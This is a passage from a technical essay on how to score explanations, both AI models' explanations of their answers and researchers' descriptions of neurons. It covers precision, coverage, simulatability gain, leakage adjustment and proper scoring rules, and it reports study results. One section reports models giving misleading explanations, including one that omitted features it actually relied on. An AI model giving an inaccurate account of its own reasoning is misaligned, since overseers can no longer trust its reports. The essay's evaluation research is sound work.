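*Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien, 2025) reports a test of the formula in which people guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a box of twelve. They could name as many of the four colours as they liked. The formula fitted their guesses fairly well, but it failed for a box with five balls of one colour, three each of two others and one of the last. It predicted that most people would name two colours, but most named one or three. This makes sense, because naming two would mean choosing arbitrarily between the two colours with three balls each.

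A bigger problem for a general-purpose score is that a sensible J for one question can be far too low for another. In a later post, Dorst and Mandelkern consider an election in which three candidates have 45%, 35% and 20% chances of winning. Naming only the favourite is the best guess if J is above about 6. If the favourite instead has a 50% chance, one rival has 10% and forty others have 1% each, J has to be over 2,000 for that guess to be best, although it seems at least as reasonable as in the first election.

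Among the sparrow explanations, D ("I weigh the relevant facts about the animal") is vague, so it corresponds to a wide range. "All birds can fly" is more like a narrow range, because it commits the speaker to definite answers.

### Descriptions of single neurons

Researchers who study the inside of AI models face a closer version of the problem. They write short descriptions of what activates a neuron, a small unit of a network that produces a number, its activation, for each input. A good description lets people predict which new inputs will activate the neuron.

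Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the ways to score a description with a neuron that responds only to pets. The test set has six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Four common scores are:

- **Recall:** the share of the activating pictures that fit the description.
- **Precision:** the share of the pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron.
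- **Intersection over union (IoU):** the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do at least one of these.
- **F1:** the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
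| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

"Pet" ties with "animal" on recall and with "dog" and "cat" on precision, but only "pet" scores 1 on IoU and F1. These two scores always rank descriptions in the same order, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU).

Many studies have nevertheless used something close to recall alone. A common method is to show people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. This takes little effort, but an overly broad description such as "animal" would pass easily.

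Two earlier studies had found that overly broad descriptions can score well. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked descriptions that GPT-4 had written for neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. The original project had scored each description by having GPT-4 use it to predict the neuron's activations on ten texts, five with the highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues tested 300 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8 out of 1. On new sentences, the descriptions had an average precision of only 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50.

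The original score could miss that a description is too broad. Suppose a neuron activates only for "2000", but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the description will almost always get a perfect score. A test that deliberately includes both years would give a precision of 0.5.

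*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's internal activity into many features, which researchers describe in the same way as neurons. One feature activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but a description that covered every "stop" still scored well. Gao and colleagues warn that this problem gets worse as features become more specific.

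Overly broad descriptions are still a problem. In an informal check, *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about half of its feature descriptions had an F1 of at least 99.5%, while the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

### Testing the scores themselves

Oikarinen and colleagues devised two tests that any sensible score should pass. Both tests start with a correct description and labels showing which inputs fit it.

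- The **Missing Labels test** removes a random half of the positive labels, as if the description were too narrow.
- The **Extra Labels test** adds positive labels to random inputs until there are twice as many, as if the description were too broad.

Either change makes the description worse, so its score should fall. A scoring method passes if the score falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in both tests. The researchers tried 18 methods on real neurons from vision and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched their descriptions perfectly. These are some of the results for real neurons:

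| Scoring method | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

Only five methods passed the tests: F1, IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines precision and recall over a range of cut-offs. Correlation failed when half of the inputs were chosen for having the highest activations, as in the original scoring of the GPT-4 descriptions. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) later used correlation across all inputs in a study with human raters because it passes these tests.

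These metrics fail mainly because most neurons activate rarely. Suppose a neuron responds to one input in a thousand and its description misses half of these. The description still agrees with the neuron on 99.95% of inputs, so accuracy hardly changes, but IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. Precision and recall fail because each ignores one kind of error.

Passing these tests is only a minimum requirement. Oikarinen and colleagues also took neurons whose function they knew and measured how reliably each method scored the correct description above wrong ones. Correlation did best, at 0.88 out of 1, while F1 and IoU reached 0.81. Precision reached 0.80 even though it fails the Missing Labels test, perhaps because few of the wrong descriptions were just narrower versions of the right one.

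### Multiplying precision by coverage

These scores don't carry over directly to a model's explanations of its answers. Explaining a neuron as "pet" gives a prediction for every picture, because it implies that the neuron will not respond to a bear. But "sparrows can fly" implies nothing about bears, so an explanation of an answer can give no prediction for a case, as well as a right or wrong one.

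The simplest way to include breadth is to fix a pool of questions and multiply precision by coverage, the share of the pool that the explanation settles. The results for the ten sparrow questions are below, with two alternatives. As before, the simulator makes no prediction when the explanation doesn't settle the answer.

| Explanation | Precision | Coverage | Product | F1 | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
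| A: "Sparrows can fly." | 1.00 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2 |
| B: "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless." | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 7 |
| C: "All birds can fly." | 0.57 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 1 |
| D: "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal." | Undefined | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

The product has the advantage of ranking B first. It also gives D a score of 0 instead of leaving it out of the average, so a model can't improve its results by replacing its worse explanations with empty ones.

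But the product is just the share of the pool that the reader predicts correctly, like Hong and Roth's overall accuracy, so it doesn't really combine two qualities. It is a kind of recall, and it has the same weakness that recall has for neurons. If B also included the false claims that dogs can fly and that bats and bees cannot, its product would still be 0.70, because a wrong prediction scores the same as no prediction.

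F1 does count these errors. Recall here is the share of the model's ten answers that a reader of the explanation predicts correctly, and precision is the same as before. The three false claims lower B's F1 from 0.82 to 0.70.

Another option is to subtract wrong predictions from right ones, which puts A ahead of C. Goldsmith and colleagues describe memory experiments in which participants earned 25 cents for each correct answer, lost 25 cents for each wrong one, and could decline to answer. When the penalty was ten times the reward, they declined more often and were more accurate. With that penalty, C would score −26, far worse than D, which misleads nobody.

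Multiplying precision by generality instead of coverage needs no fixed pool, but brings back the problem of measuring similarity. With the similarities assumed earlier, A scores 0.05, C 0.22 and B 0.38, which is a sensible order. With word overlap, A scores 1.00, above B at 0.78.

### The pool and the weight

The product also depends heavily on the questions in the pool:

| Pool | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
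| The original ten questions | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Penguins, ostriches and kiwis replaced by owls, herons and robins | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Eagles and gulls replaced by emus and cassowaries | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Ninety questions about cooking added | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

C can tie with B or with A, depending on which birds are in the pool. Adding unrelated questions doesn't change how the explanations rank, but it makes them all look almost useless, so a product of 0.07 can't be interpreted without a description of the pool.

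The weight given to breadth matters too. One way to vary it is to raise coverage to a power w before multiplying:

| w | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

A scores higher than C when w is below about 0.45, and C scores higher when w is above that. The data don't determine the right value of w. B never scores lower than the others, because it is at least as good as they are on both measures.

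A score of this kind needs questions that don't depend on the explanation. Oikarinen et al. point out that when a model generates test inputs to fit a neuron's description, researchers have no reliable record of which other inputs fit it, so the scores they can use favour narrow descriptions. Chen et al. and Limpijankit et al. also generated their questions to suit each explanation, so the product of precision and coverage can't be calculated from their results.

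Huang and colleagues measured precision on sentences written to fit the description, measured recall on text in which the neuron had activated, and combined the two into an F1 score. Researchers could make a similar compromise for a chatbot's explanations by estimating precision from generated questions and coverage from a sample of real ones, though the precision might not hold for the real questions.

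The questions should also be new to the model that writes the explanation, because otherwise it could list the individual answers and score well on the product and F1 too.

### One number, a pair or a threshold

A single number makes it easy to rank many explanations, but it doesn't show what kind of mistake an explanation leads to. C has a product of 0.40 because its reader makes seven predictions and gets three wrong. An explanation that led to four predictions, all correct, would have the same product and be much safer to rely on.

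Reporting precision and coverage separately preserves this difference. It also shows when the two don't need to be weighted, as with B, and leaves the choice between A and C to people who know how much harm an error would do. Some work on neurons does this too. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), for example, reports one score that penalises broad descriptions of features and another that penalises narrow ones.

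Setting a precision threshold also avoids the need for a weight. Anchors looks for the rule with the most coverage among those that are at least 95% precise. Goldsmith and colleagues consider a similar strategy for eyewitnesses, who might give the most exact time they are at least 90% sure of. They contrast it with weighing accuracy against informativeness for each possible answer and choosing the best. In the sparrow example, a 95% threshold rules out C, and B has the most coverage of those left.

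A threshold suits cases where people will act on the predictions and need a minimum level of reliability. But under a 95% threshold, an explanation with 94% precision counts as worthless and one with 95% counts as good enough, regardless of how much each covers. A threshold is also hard to check, because showing with 95% confidence that an explanation's precision is at least 95% would take 59 independent predictions without a mistake. B's seven correct predictions only rule out a precision below about 65%.

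For most studies, it is probably best to report precision and coverage on a fixed pool, along with the number of predictions. Someone who needs a single number, for example to pick the best of several explanations automatically, can subtract a penalty for each wrong prediction. The data don't determine the size of this penalty, but it is easier to decide how much worse a wrong prediction is than no prediction than to choose a value for w.

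## Measuring the gain over no explanation

Precision and coverage both count every correct prediction that follows from an explanation, including those the reader would have made without it. If a model has just answered that sparrows can fly, most people would expect it to answer the same about gulls, whatever explanation it gave. To measure how much the explanation helped, an experimenter needs a baseline, which is the simulator's accuracy given only the original question and answer.

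Chen and colleagues didn't measure how accurately simulators predict the model without an explanation, so it is hard to tell how good their precision of about 80% on StrategyQA is. If a simulator would have been right on 78% of the same questions without the explanations, they added almost nothing.

### Simulatability gain

Mayne and colleagues use two measures of the improvement. Simulatability gain is the plain difference, and normalized simulatability gain (NSG) divides it by the largest improvement possible:

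gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

NSG = gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a simulator correctly predicts 70% of a model's answers without explanations and 80% with them. The gain is 10 percentage points out of a possible 30, so the NSG is one third. A rise from 90% to about 93% would also give an NSG of one third, because it also removes a third of the simulator's mistakes.

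An NSG of 1 means that every prediction is correct with the explanations, and 0 means that the explanations don't help. A negative NSG means that they make predictions less accurate, and it has no fixed lower limit. A fall in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.80 gives an NSG of −1, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.50 gives −4.

Both measures are net figures. An NSG of one third could mean that the explanations corrected 10 of 30 mistakes and changed nothing else, or that they corrected 16 and turned 6 correct predictions into mistakes. Hong and Roth describe people who first predicted correctly with a simple rule of thumb, then switched to a wrong prediction because of a persuasive but irrelevant detail. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police officers' work dangerous. Over the whole human study, the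 rise in accuracy corresponds to an NSG of only about 5%.

The result also depends on what the simulator sees in the baseline. In an extra experiment on the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues hid the original question and answer from the baseline simulator, as well as the explanation. The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, went from the smallest gain in its family in the standard test to the largest. It gives nearly the same answer to everything, so a simulator learns a lot from seeing one answer. The standard baseline is better for judging explanations because the gain then excludes what the simulator learns from the original question and answer alone.

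### When the explanation gives away the answer

An earlier correction, from *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), dealt with a different way to get an undeserved score. The simulator in that paper had to predict a model's answer to the same question that the explanation was about, so an explanation could succeed just by restating the answer. For example, one question asks what marathon runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, with the options passing out, death and exhaustion. The explanation is "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted." A simulator could pick the model's answer from this without reading the question.

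Hase and colleagues call this leakage. They don't consider it a fault in itself, since people's explanations usually leak too: about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on a second task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. But they wanted to know whether an explanation offers anything beyond the leak. Their score, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS), works like this:

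1. The simulator predicts the model's answer three times: from the question alone, from the explanation alone, and from both.
2. If the explanation alone is enough for a correct prediction, the example goes in the leaking group. Otherwise, it goes in the non-leaking group.
3. For each example, the experimenter subtracts the result with the question alone from the result with both, counting a correct prediction as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The difference is −1, 0 or 1.
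4. The experimenter averages the differences within each group, then takes the mean of the two averages.

As a formula:

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁), where LASₖ = (1 / nₖ) × Σ (1{correct with x and e} − 1{correct with x}), summed over group k

Here x is the question and e is the explanation. Group 1 contains the leaking examples, group 0 contains the others, and nₖ is the number of examples in group k.

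Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 10 points, while the other 10 lower it by 20 points. The plain gain is 7 points, but LAS is −5 because it weights the two groups equally. This keeps the more common leaking explanations from dominating the score. But when nearly every explanation leaks, the few that don't determine half the score, so LAS can be noisy.

The adjustment changed the rankings considerably. On the common-sense questions, explanations written by people gave the simulator 90.1% accuracy and had a LAS of 14.7 points. One model's explanations gave it higher accuracy, 92.3%, but had a LAS of −1.3, indistinguishable from zero. On the second task, another model's explanations had a LAS of −15.8 despite 93.7% accuracy.

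The simulator was a small language model, T5-Base, so three of the researchers checked it by doing its task themselves on 600 examples. Their results correlated fairly well with the simulator's on which explanations leaked the answer (0.53), but less well on which ones helped (0.29). Crowd workers also rated the explanations. Their ratings were unrelated to LAS, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer.

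Counterfactual tests mostly avoid this problem, because the simulator already has the original answer and repeating it in the explanation adds nothing. But an explanation can still reveal the answer to the new question. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, the original and new questions are about the same Wikipedia passage. One of the paper's examples of a helpful chain of thought states that the passage doesn't mention an Office of Eastern Medicine. The new question asks when that office was founded. The simulator correctly predicts that the model will decline to answer, but it has to infer almost nothing about how the model reasons.

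### Results for 18 models

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The questions came from seven datasets. Six contain records of people, and the model has to predict something about each person:

- whether a patient has heart disease
- whether a patient has diabetes
- whether a patient's breast cancer will return
- whether an employee will leave
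- whether a person earns more than $50,000
- whether a bank customer will open a term deposit

The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of an original question and a counterfactual, for 7,000 in total.

For the six sets of records, the researchers sorted numbers such as age into ranges, then looked for real records that differed from the original in at most two features. Using real records avoids impossible cases. They tried an existing method that changes one feature at a time, but it produced a company executive on an entry-level salary and a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause "at or after age 40". They also chose counterfactuals whose correct answers varied.

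Five language models served as simulators, and the researchers averaged their accuracy. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points and an NSG of 11% to 37%. Some of the results were:

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Gain (points) | NSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 3.8 | 11.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 10.8 | 36.5% |
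| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 9.6 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 7.4 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 7.8 | 30.8% |

Accounting for the baseline changes the ranking. Of the 18 models, Gemini 3 Flash has the highest prediction accuracy with explanations but only the tenth-highest NSG, because its answers were the easiest to predict without them. The small Gemma 3 4B has the highest NSG. Larger models did better within the Qwen 3 family, but there was no clear trend among the proprietary models.

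NSG also varied widely between datasets. It was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the driving dilemmas, where the explanations of every Gemma 3 model made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B had an NSG of −30.4% on the dilemmas.

### Misleading explanations and random answers

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five simulators make the wrong prediction after reading it. The share of such cases ranged from 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash to 15.1% for Qwen 3 0.6B. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained its prediction of a person's income without mentioning race or marital status, but changed the prediction when those features changed.

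The wider pattern doesn't support the idea that models make such omissions to hide their use of sensitive features. A change of race, sex or age in the income data did not make a misleading explanation more likely, while a difference in radiation therapy in the breast cancer data made one 1.83 times as likely. The researchers suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the features that matter most to the task.

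The word "misleading" is a little too strong for the cases counted. The definition doesn't require the simulators to have been right before they read the explanation, so they might have got some of these cases wrong without it.

Others may come from randomness, because a model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. To measure this, the researchers ran two models repeatedly and calculated the NSG of an ideal simulator that always predicts the model's most common answer. It was 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured NSGs were 35.6% and 34.9%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall. Qwen's explanations achieved a somewhat larger share of the ideal simulator's NSG than Gemma's did (46% against 38%), although their measured NSGs are nearly the same.

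These ceilings also help estimate how many misleading explanations could be due to randomness in the model's answers. Qwen 3 32B's ceiling of 77.8% corresponds to an accuracy of about 93.6%, so even an ideal simulator would be wrong about 6.4% of the time. Its explanations were misleading 7.4% of the time, and in principle most of those could be cases where the model happened to give its less common answer. For Gemma 3 27B, an ideal simulator would be wrong 2.6% of the time and explanations were misleading 6.2% of the time, so randomness can account for less than half of the misleading cases.

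### Explanations from another model

A gain shows that the text helped, but perhaps any sensible text would have. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models from each family:

| Family | NSG, own explanation | NSG, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
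| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations were better in every family, by a statistically significant 1.7 to 4.3 points. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some access to their own reasoning that an outside observer lacks.

In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that the person had joined the company recently, while Claude's emphasized a combination of low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models then gave different answers about a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five simulators predicted the model's answer correctly when given its own explanation and incorrectly when given the other model's.

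In the same table, another model's explanation provides 88% to 95% of the benefit, which suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on self-knowledge. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* found a bigger difference but a similar pattern. When a simulator was given chains of thought from Llama 3 8B, the share of answers it predicted exactly rose by 24.0 percentage points for Llama's own answers and by an average of 18.2 points for other models' answers.

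The shared part of the gain is still useful. Two models that give the same answer may well have reached it for similar reasons, in which case one model's explanation also describes the other. And someone who only wants to predict a model has no reason to care where the useful information came from. But the full NSG overstates a model's self-knowledge. A better measure is the difference between the gain from the model's own explanations and the gain from another model's.

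Part of the shared gain seems to come from correcting a bias in the simulators. When the model's answer stayed the same, simulators without explanations wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time, presumably because they assumed an edit must matter. With explanations, they did so 12% to 20% of the time. A useful follow-up would be to measure how much of the gain remains when the baseline prompt warns simulators that small edits often change nothing.

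Hong and Roth found the opposite tendency. Their simulators often repeated the model's original answer, and explanations usually reduced this, especially when that answer was factually wrong. A baseline's biases, and how much an explanation can correct them, evidently depend on the questions and the simulator.

### What a fixed set of questions changes

Mayne and colleagues fix their questions in advance and make the simulator answer all of them, so vague or overly specific explanations can't raise its score much. In the sparrow example, the simulator might repeat the model's original answer, yes, unless the explanation implies something else. It would then get six of the ten questions right without any explanation.

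| Explanation | Correct with explanation | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Sparrows can fly." | 6 | 0 |
| B: "Birds fly unless their kind is flightless." | 9 | 0.75 |
| C: "All birds can fly." | 6 | 0 |
| D: "I weigh the relevant facts about the animal." | 6 | 0 |
| "All birds can fly, and no other animal can." | 5 | −0.25 |

Explanation A had perfect precision, but it scores zero here because the simulator already expected a yes to the two rewordings. D also scores zero, and its score counts toward the average, whereas D is left out when simulators may decline to predict. C scores zero too, even though it leads to false predictions about three birds, because this simulator would have made the same mistakes without it.

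A fixed set of questions measures breadth only within that set. Suppose it contained just the seven questions about birds. B would get all seven right and have an NSG of 1. So would "Any animal whose wings can lift it can fly", even though it also answers the questions about bats, bees and dogs. On the full set of ten, the broader explanation gets every answer right, while B gets the question about the dog wrong.

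The neighbourhood in the main experiment is small, since the records have 8 to 13 features and at most two change. An explanation that holds only for patients very like the original could therefore score as well as one that holds for all patients. When Mayne and colleagues allowed up to one, three or five features to differ, the NSG of Qwen 3 32B fell at each step. They expected this because they think of an explanation as a local description of the model. An NSG is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the questions were from the original.

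More distant questions would test breadth better, but they would require simulators to know more about the model's beliefs, as with the pea and the dollar bill. A study could report NSG separately for near and distant questions.

### Gains when simulators may decline

Hong and Roth measured larger gains than Mayne's group, partly because of how they scored refusals. They tested explanations by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 on StrategyQA with two simulators, and these were the average gains in overall accuracy:

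| Simulator | Chain of thought | Post-hoc |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (weaker) | 0.302 | 0.315 |
| GPT-4.1 (stronger) | 0.149 | 0.156 |

Overall accuracy counts a refusal to predict as a mistake, and simulators refused much more often without an explanation. This difference in refusals explains most of the 33-point gain in the condition described earlier, where GPT-3.5 Turbo predicted GPT-4's answers and the guess rate rose far more than selective accuracy.

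For a yes/no question, though, someone who has no idea can guess right half the time. If each refusal counted as half a correct answer, accuracy in this condition would have risen from 69.3% to 85.0%, a gain of about 16 points. The same adjustment roughly halves the average gains for both simulators, to about 0.15 for the weaker one and 0.08 for the stronger one. Even these figures may be too high, because a simulator that had to answer might do better than chance on the questions it declined.

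The right version depends on the purpose. If a wrong prediction would have serious consequences, an explanation that lets people predict with good reason is more useful than one that only replaces lucky guesses, and halving the gain understates its value. Studies are safer to compare if simulators must answer every time or report a probability for each answer. When Hong and Roth made people answer every time, the gain was two points.

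Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations barely differ in the table. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, where the simulator always gave an answer, chains of thought raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points, while post-hoc explanations raised it by only 3 to 4. Mayne and colleagues found the reverse for the Qwen 3 models, where the explanations written for users gave a higher NSG than the raw reasoning, which was more than five times as long. The chains of thought in the reading task may have helped mainly because they showed what the passage did and didn't contain.

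### Instability near the ceiling

NSG is unreliable when the baseline is high. With 100 questions, one more correct prediction raises NSG by 3.3 points if the baseline is 70%, but by 20 points if it is 95%. If the baseline is 100%, NSG is undefined. This could easily happen in the sparrow example, because a simulator that assumes the model answers questions about animals correctly would get all ten predictions right without an explanation. Explanation C might then lead the simulator to make three mistakes, but NSG could not be used to measure the harm.

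Calculating NSG for each dataset and then averaging the results makes the problem worse. Suppose explanations raise accuracy from 0.50 to 0.60 on one dataset and lower it from 0.98 to 0.96 on another of the same size. The two NSGs are 0.2 and −1, and their average of −0.4 suggests that the explanations are harmful. But average accuracy rose from 0.74 to 0.78, which gives an NSG of 0.15. Mayne and colleagues average the accuracies first, and their baselines of 64% to 75% are far enough below the ceiling to keep the ratio stable. Other researchers can avoid the worst problems by doing the same and by reporting the plain gain alongside NSG.

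### Dependence on the simulator

Explanations help a knowledgeable simulator less, and normalizing only partly corrects for this. In Mayne and colleagues' breakdown by simulator, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9%, an NSG of 34%. Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%, an NSG of only 23%, though on a smaller sample. A strong simulator's remaining mistakes may be harder to correct, or more of them may come from randomness.

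NSG is reasonable for comparing models within one study. The five simulators ranked the 18 models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale where 0 is no agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and leaving out any one simulator hardly changed the overall ranking. But the claim that explanations remove a third of mistakes holds only for these simulators and these questions.

Some results hold for every simulator tested. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour in real conversations and asked simulators whether a specific edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. They used a baseline to evaluate three tools for reading a model's internal activity: sparse autoencoders and two that describe the activity in ordinary language.

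The main simulator, Claude Opus 4.8, saw the conversation and could consult one of the tools up to five times. It predicted no better than from the conversation alone, and the same was true of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tools changed its predictions, sometimes by revealing something useful, but they misled it about as much as they helped. A study that reported only accuracy with the tools would not have shown that they failed to improve prediction.

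### Simulators that solve the task themselves

Poché and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about automated tests, which is whether the simulator uses the explanation at all. A baseline removes the points that come from the simulator's own knowledge of the task, but a gain close to zero could still mean either that the explanation contained nothing new or that the simulator did the task without using it.

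Several of their results fit the second possibility. Simulators mostly made the same predictions whatever kind of explanation they received. On film reviews, they gave the correct label almost every time, although the classifier they were supposed to imitate was wrong on half the reviews. Telling a simulator explicitly to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Explanations produced statistically significant gains for some simulators, but these were small compared with the variation between runs. The pattern reversed for one of the four simulators, Llama 3.1 8B.

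Hiding the labels stops simulators from relying on the labels' meanings. But the researchers included a deliberately useless explanation that only revealed the hidden labels, and it did best in that test. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't fully solve this, since a word like "dentistry" would reveal the label just as well.

Here the no-explanation baseline is too weak, because almost any explanation will beat it by revealing the labels. A fairer baseline would be the simulator's score when given the useless explanation. Poché and colleagues recommend including such a comparison, using several simulators and choosing tasks that simulators can't easily solve from prior knowledge.

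Their results may not apply to stronger simulators. The simulators they tested had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason before answering. A more capable model might be better at setting aside the correct answer and imitating someone else's mistakes. The counterfactual tests also give the simulator a specific answer to reason from. Mayne and colleagues found gains with all five of their simulators, so those simulators must have made some use of the explanations.

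## Scoring predictions as probabilities

In the tests described so far, the simulator either chooses an answer or declines to predict, and both options lose information. A strict simulator gives the explanation "Most birds can fly" no credit, although the explanation makes it likely that the model will say yes when asked whether gulls can fly. Limpijankit and colleagues allow predictions that are sets of answers, but this only partly helps, because a reader who predicts {bus, train} can't add that the bus is much more likely.

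The simulator could instead give a probability for each answer. It would then make a forecast for every counterfactual, so nobody would have to decide which ones are simulatable. If an explanation is irrelevant to a question, the simulator would give the same forecast it would have given without the explanation.

The model's own answers are often probabilistic too. When Karvonen and colleagues studied Gemma-3-27B's mistake about a random-number function, the error appeared in about 87% of responses with the parameter names "max" and "min", 57% with "upper" and "lower", and 20% with "range" and "offset". A simulator limited to single answers would predict an error for both of the first two pairs, although the second causes far fewer errors. In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) similarly criticize tests that only record whether an edit flips a model's answer.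 Such a test counts a shift from 49% to 51% as a change, but not a much larger shift from 1% to 49%.

### Proper scoring rules

Forecasts need a scoring rule that doesn't reward exaggeration. Let p be the probability that the model answers yes, q the simulator's forecast of that probability, and L(q, a) the loss when the answer turns out to be a, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Prediction with expert evaluators' advice* (2009) calls a rule proper if, for every p and q:

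p × L(p, 1) + (1 − p) × L(p, 0) ≤ p × L(q, 1) + (1 − p) × L(q, 0)

The left side is the expected loss from forecasting the true probability, and the right side is the expected loss from forecasting anything else. The rule is strictly proper if the true probability is the only best forecast. Two common rules, both strictly proper according to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, are:

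- **Log loss:** −ln of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual answer.
- **Brier score:** (a − q)², the squared difference between the outcome and the forecast.

The absolute difference |a − q| isn't proper. If the model answers yes with probability 0.9, an honest forecast of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.18, while a forecast of 1 has one of 0.10. Accuracy is proper but not strictly proper, because it gives forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 the same score.

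### KL divergence and total variation

If the experimenter knows the model's answer probabilities, they can compare the forecast with them directly. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence does this as follows:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(a) × ln(P(a) / Q(a)), summed over the possible answers a

P(a) is the model's probability of giving answer a, and Q(a) is the simulator's forecast of that probability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q is the forecast's expected log loss minus the expected log loss of a perfect forecast. It is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. *Proper local scoring rules* (2011) notes that every proper rule yields a divergence in this way. For the Brier score on a yes-or-no question, the divergence is (p − q)², where p is the model's probability of answering yes and q is the simulator's forecast of p.

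The subtraction matters because even a perfect forecaster has a positive expected loss when the model's answer varies from run to run. When p is 0.9, the lowest expected log loss is 0.325 and the lowest expected Brier score is 0.09. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) warns that a Brier score of exactly 0 may indicate a serious error rather than a perfect model.

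Total variation distance is simpler:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(a) − Q(a)|

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. For a yes/no question, this is |p − q|.

Suppose again that the model says yes with probability 0.9:

| Forecast of yes | KL divergence (nats) | Total variation | Squared difference |
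|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.80 | 0.640 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

If the simulator would forecast 0.5 without an explanation, a vague explanation leaves the forecast there, and the penalty is 0.37 nats. An explanation that raises the forecast to 0.8 removes about nine tenths of that penalty. An explanation that misleads the simulator into a confident forecast of 0.1 raises the penalty to almost five times the original 0.37 nats.

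The measures rank the last row differently. Its forecast of 0.99 is slightly closer to 0.9 than 0.8 is, so it scores better on total variation and the squared difference. But its KL divergence is almost four times as high as that of 0.8, because the simulator gave a 1% chance to something that happens 10% of the time.

Total variation can also reward exaggeration when the simulator is unsure how the model behaves. Suppose the simulator assigns a 60% chance to the model saying yes with probability 0.9, and a 40% chance to it saying yes with probability 0.1. Its honest forecast is the average, 0.58, with an expected total variation of 0.38. Forecasting 0.9 instead lowers this to 0.32. Expected KL divergence is lowest at 0.58, so KL divergence is the safer main score.

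### The sparrow explanations as forecasts

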